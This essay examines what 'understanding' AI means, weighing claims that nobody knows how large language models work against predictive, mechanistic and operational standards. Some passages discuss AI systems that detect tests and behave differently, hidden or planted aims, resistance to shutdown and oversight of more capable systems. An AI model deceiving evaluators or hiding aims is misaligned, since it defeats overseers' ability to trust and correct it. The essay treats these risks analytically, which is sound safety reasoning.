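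The best evidence for the third demonstration is the set of curve detectors that one of Olah's colleagues wrote by hand. It falls short of what Soares asked for, because programmers already knew other ways to detect curves. He made a similar point about Nanda's modular addition network, saying that studying it would have taught people a new algorithm if nobody had known that rotations can be used to add. Lisa Schut and colleagues came closer in 2025, when they extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that called for those ideas. But they taught the ideas through example positions, and nobody turned the ideas into a hand-written program that plays like AlphaZero.

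The third demonstration may also be too much to require. In another online argument about whether people have "no idea" what goes on inside networks, one participant pointed out that he knew a great deal about a video game and could edit its saved files, though he could never have written the game himself. Being unable to build something by hand shows that some understanding is missing, but not how much.

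Several readers objected that there is already a science of deep learning, some of it about high-level behaviour. Soares replied with an analogy, which a colleague wrote down. Someone studies a program's binary code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs, without knowing that a programmer wrote the original in a readable language. She might correctly work out what each instruction does, how the computer caches data, and which stretches of memory serve which general purpose. She might then conclude that there was nothing deeper to find, even though she still didn't know the program as its author does.

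The analogy shows how someone can know many true things about a system and still miss the level that matters. But it assumes that a readable version exists. Every binary program of this kind came from source code, while a network's weights came from training. Researchers still found a compact description of how a network does modular addition. It is an open question whether a language model's ability to write a sonnet has one, and Gyges doubts it.

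One commenter raised a more basic objection to Soares, who seemed to think that people can't be confident in a network's high-level properties unless they know the algorithms that produce them. The commenter thought this too hasty, because knowing how to train a network that will behave well in new situations is different from knowing how to rewrite it as a clean, efficient machine. The commenter also thought there might be a theory of the high-level properties that doesn't mention the algorithms.

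The Wright brothers, whom both sides brought up, tested about 200 small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel in 1901 and designed their aircraft from the resulting tables. A satisfactory mathematical theory of lift came only in the following years. Scaling laws similarly let people design something large from measurements of something small. However, the brothers' tables gave them the lift figures they needed, while scaling laws predict average error, and people mostly want to know about an AI system's abilities and aims.

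*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes theorists' progress in explaining why large networks do so well on new data. As models grow, their error on new data often rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Classical statistics suggested instead that a model with too many adjustable numbers would fit the noise in its training data and do badly on anything else. Researchers can now partly explain double descent, but the same paper finds a large gap between descriptions of a network's low-level mechanisms and descriptions of its behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) expresses optimism that a theory of training, which does not yet exist, will emerge and could explain how and why mechanisms form.

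The objection is sound, but nobody yet has the theory it calls for. "AI is no longer a science" is wrong as a description of the whole field. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls interpretability "the Strange Science", because researchers apply the methods that physicists use on the weather to something people made. Soares was right about the narrower point that companies build the most capable systems without a science that would pass his tests.

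### "We have no idea how our AIs work"

*Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong, supports a narrower claim than its title. According to the post, researchers know how training behaves and how they have laid out a model's calculations, but they don't know which algorithms the model uses to turn an input into an output. The post compares this to watching an encrypted computation without the key. It also says most people assume that ChatGPT is ordinary software and that a programmer wrote and understands everything it does, and that telling them otherwise might increase support for regulation.

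The modest version of the claim is true of large models by the mechanistic standard. The "no idea" version is false by all three standards, and several commenters objected to it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divided the things people make into two groups. An expert can usually give a straightforward answer to "why is it doing that?" for the first group, which includes planes, bridges, hand-written AI programs and the Linux operating system, but usually not for the second, which includes plant cultivars (varieties that people have bred), most medicines and trained AI models. Yet Byrnes thought it would be at least a little misleading to go around announcing that we have no idea how plant cultivars work.

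Another commenter noted that the public has worried about genetically engineered crops for this reason. If anything reassured people, it was that farmers had altered plants for thousands of years without the disasters critics feared. AI models don't have a long record like this to serve as evidence.

The post's author replied that AI's place in the second group should make people more worried than they were when they thought of it as ordinary software, not exactly as relaxed as they are about tomatoes. This is right, because the grouping is a poor guide to danger. As one commenter pointed out, computer viruses belong in the same group as bridges, and biological weapons in the same group as tomatoes.

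The commenter 1a3orn objected more broadly that if understanding something means reducing many tangled causes to a few labelled parts that a person can reason about, then we don't understand the weather, rocket exhaust, the immune system or one another's brains. But meteorologists forecast the weather well enough for passengers to fly without fear. Engineers can't steer a rocket's exhaust after ignition, but they can design the rocket so that the exhaust does what they want. Similarly, 1a3orn argued, developers can't predictably alter a finished language model except by further training, but they can shape it through its training data.

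This replaces the mechanistic standard with the other two, and 1a3orn backed it up with four predictions. They have fared reasonably well.

| 1a3orn's prediction from 2023 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Every language model that is good at chess will have had plenty of chess in its training data | No clear exception, though companies keep most training data secret |
| The first good agents will have trained on examples of agents at work, and will be best where such data is best | Largely right |
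| Somebody could build a very effective agent that does much worse than GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | Not properly tested |
| Even when interpretability is 20 times better, developers will still use training to give models new behaviour | Right about training, though "20 times better" has no agreed meaning |

Agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. They are strongest in programming, where examples are plentiful and a computer can check the results. According to its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot AI generated large numbers of simulated tasks to teach the model to use tools. Developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning. As a result, much of the data used to train agents comes from the model's own attempts at tasks.

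Devstral, a fairly small model that Mistral released in 2025 for programming agents, comes closest to testing the third. It beat some open models more than ten times its size on a test of fixing real software. But the general model it came from scored only about six points below GPT-4 on the knowledge test MMLU, so Devstral isn't the ignorant but effective agent that 1a3orn had in mind.

The first and fourth predictions were safe, and a forecaster earns little credit for beating a baseline that everyone else also beats. Any model trained on a large part of the web will have processed a lot of text about chess, and few people in 2023 would have bet that training would fail.

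The experiment with insecure code was a harder test. Betley and colleagues altered GPT-4o through its training data, as 1a3orn recommends, and specialists were surprised when seemingly unrelated behaviour changed too. But 1a3orn had also complained that safety researchers were neglecting how models generalise from their training data, which is what went wrong here.

The main reply to both comparisons was that tomatoes, medicines and weather don't resist us. A drug can't hurt people who never take it, and a new plant won't evade control except in the ways plants usually do. The comparison with other people's brains is harder to dismiss, but one commenter observed that people's preferences are mostly not too strange and their abilities are not superhuman. Both may be false of an AI smarter than we are.

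Plant breeders can rely on field trials because a plant grows the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. If an AI system can tell a trial from actual use, a good result in the trial is weaker evidence of how the system will behave in use. This affects how much people need to understand AI, but it doesn't show that they understand it any less than they understand rocket exhaust.

It also assumes that a system that can outthink people will resist them. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that KataGo easily beats people at Go and does nothing to stop them from switching it off. Great ability at one task therefore doesn't by itself lead to resistance. But KataGo only chooses moves on a Go board, so it is weak evidence about agents that work on a company's computers and can read messages about their own replacement.

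### Known mechanisms and unknown algorithms

In 2023, Matt Welsh wrote in CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, that nobody actually understands how large AI models work. The computer scientist Robin Hill answered him on CACM's blog. She argued that people are puzzled because they look inside a network that recognises dogs and can't find a part for the wet nose or the ears. She saw no reason to expect such parts. Europeans once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and nobody would expect a network to contain those. Hill concluded that deep learning is a "white box" and that we just can't force its results into our familiar concepts.

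She was right that a network need not share our concepts. However, the mechanistic standard requires only an explanation that a person can follow, even if it uses concepts that nobody had in mind beforehand. Nanda and colleagues found circles and five frequencies in a network that adds. Schools don't teach addition this way, but a patient reader can follow every step.

Guest and colleagues took a harder line in May 2026. They regard it as "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend mysterianism, the view that the human mind is beyond human understanding, to engineered systems. Experts know a network's structure, its purpose and the function its designers want it to approximate. Guest and colleagues argue that "understanding" has become part of a sales pitch, in which companies make their products seem more remarkable by making them mysterious.

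They give two examples of the talk they oppose. One is the open letter's phrase about digital minds that no one "can" understand, which can be read as a claim that understanding is impossible. Nobody has shown that, and progress on small networks gives some reason to doubt it. The other is a 2023 statement by OpenAI researchers that "we do not understand how they work". This describes a gap in present knowledge and is no more mystical than a doctor's admission that she doesn't know how lithium steadies mood.

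A company can profit from claiming that AI is poorly understood or that it is well understood. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in AI when it told two governments that AI was no longer a mystery.

Alon Zakai, who blogs as kripken and whose chess program illustrated Marr's levels, replied to Guest and colleagues in June 2026. He agreed with much of their paper, including its criticism of hype. But he argued that the things they list as known belong to Marr's top and bottom levels, and that the algorithms in between remain unknown. He thinks scientists are only being humble when they say so.

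Much of their disagreement is about a question that Guest and colleagues ask: if we understand one unit of a network, why shouldn't we understand thousands? A single unit works roughly like logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Statisticians have understood logistic regression for decades.

Zakai answered that a group of units can do things that no single unit can. The classic example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose it switches on when

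*w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *b* > 0,

where *x* and *y* are the inputs, each 0 or 1, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are numbers that training can adjust. The task sets four conditions.

| Inputs | What the unit should do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Switch on | *w*₁ + *b* > 0 |
| 0 and 1 | Switch on | *w*₂ + *b* > 0 |
| 0 and 0 | Stay off | *b* ≤ 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Stay off | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0 |

Adding the first two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Adding the last two gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. They can't both be true, so no choice of numbers will work. Three units can do it. One switches on if at least one input is on, another if both are, and the third if the first unit is on and the second is off.

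Someone who knew all about single units could work out what these three units do together. She couldn't do the same for a network with billions of weights, and knowing about single units wouldn't tell her what to look for. Zakai compares this to physics. A person may understand one billiard ball perfectly, but physicists learned something new when they worked out how vast numbers of colliding particles behave.

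Zakai disputes Guest and colleagues' statement that networks can only provide correlations. He argues that a network with enough units and enough repetition can in principle run any algorithm that a computer can. This shows that a network could be running almost anything, but not that training ever finds the interesting algorithms, which Zakai admits is an open question. The argument is still enough to support his main point, that if nobody knows whether a given model is doing simple statistics or something much richer, then something important about the model is unknown.

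Guest and colleagues accept that people fail to understand one thing, the data that the model has compressed and stored. They compare a network to a database, where the interesting part is the contents, not the retrieval software. Eryk Salvaggio's *The Black Box Myth* similarly argues that we know the data is why models write what they do, and that only the precise mechanism is unknown.

Training data explain a lot about a model's behavior, including why it can write French and why it writes "30" more readily than "29". But they can't explain everything, because networks trained on the same data can behave differently, as Li and colleagues' small transformers did on new strings of brackets.

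Zakai also doubts that anyone can separate the data from the algorithm. In an example he borrows from the writer Ted Chiang, the best way to compress a file of a million worked sums is probably to discover the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. Describing what the compressed file contains then means describing how the calculator works. People wrote the query language for an ordinary database and know what it does, whereas training produced both a network's contents and the means of retrieving them.

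Guest and colleagues also argue that every computational system, "from pendulums to databases", will sometimes behave in ways we can't predict or control, and that experts understand these systems nonetheless. Unpredictability doesn't prove ignorance, as Zakai accepts for the double pendulum, but an unpredictable system may still be poorly understood. Physicists can say why a double pendulum becomes unpredictable and roughly how soon, whereas nobody could have given a similar account of GPT-4o's behavior after it was trained on insecure code.

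The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Anthropic researchers who wrote in 2023 that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it led to the behaviour they saw. Guest and colleagues could accept the first claim, and Zakai accepts both.

The remaining question is whether the first half counts as a "known mechanism". Philosophers who study mechanisms have a demanding standard for this. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a complete mechanistic explanation has to give the structural details at every relevant level. Some of these philosophers doubt that a neural network is a mechanism at all, because the network's definition leaves out the physical machine that runs it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for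 settling questions about a model's causes by calling it next-token prediction or matrix multiplication. Guest and colleagues' claim is true of the architecture but, by the mechanistic standard, false of what most large networks have learned.

### Five common claims

The table gives verdicts on five claims about large language models under each of the three standards. "True" means that people lack the kind of understanding in question.

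| Claim | Predictive standard | Mechanistic standard | Operational standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have no idea how AI works" | False: people forecast average error and many successes and failures | False: they know the architecture and have found some algorithms | False: they build models and improve them on purpose |
| "Nobody knows how training works" | Partly true: loss is predictable, but side effects can surprise specialists | Partly true: every step is known, but not fully why the result does so well on new data | False: developers run and adjust it routinely |
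| "Nobody can say why a model gave this answer" | Partly true: forecasters can sometimes say how a changed question would change the answer | Partly true: researchers have traced parts of some answers, but no complete account exists for a large model | Partly true: people have found and suppressed causes of some mistakes, but rival diagnoses can lead to working repairs |
| "Nobody knows what the next model will be able to do" | Partly true: some scores are predictable, but many new abilities are not | True: nobody can examine algorithms that training hasn't produced yet | Partly true: developers can aim for an ability, but others arrive unplanned |
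| "Nobody can rule out a hidden aim in a model" | True: good behaviour in tests fits both an honest model and one that is pretending | True: this would require an account of nearly everything the model computes | True: auditors often find planted aims, but finding nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there |

People repeat the first claim most, and it is the easiest to refute. The last is the hardest to answer and gets much less attention outside the field.

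Which standard should count depends on what someone has to decide. A translation agency that wants a model to draft the same sort of contract every day needs to know how often the model makes mistakes and which clauses it gets wrong. The agency can learn most of that by checking a few hundred drafts. It also needs to be able to correct the drafts and return to its old method if the model gets worse, but it doesn't need to understand the model's algorithm.

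If the agency starts to use the model for medical leaflets, or lets it send documents to clients without a check, the model's record with contracts becomes less informative because the cases have changed. The agency would like to know what the model's accuracy depends on, for instance whether it follows the meaning of a sentence or relies on standard contract phrases. This question concerns only one part of the mechanism, much as doctors made lithium safer by learning how the kidneys remove it. If nobody can answer it, the agency can begin with a few leaflets, have a person check them all, and extend the model's role slowly. That works as long as the agency can see and undo the mistakes.

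Overseers can't safely assume either condition for a system more capable than they are. They may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good, and the system may detect when they are testing it. A long record of good behaviour is then weaker evidence, and overseers can't repair faults they never see. Evidence that doesn't depend on the system's behaviour becomes much more valuable, which is the best argument for the mechanistic standard. A well-tested theory of how training shapes a system's aims might serve instead, as Soares's critic suggested. Without either, overseers can still restrict the system's access, but choosing the restrictions requires predicting what it could do with the access that remains.
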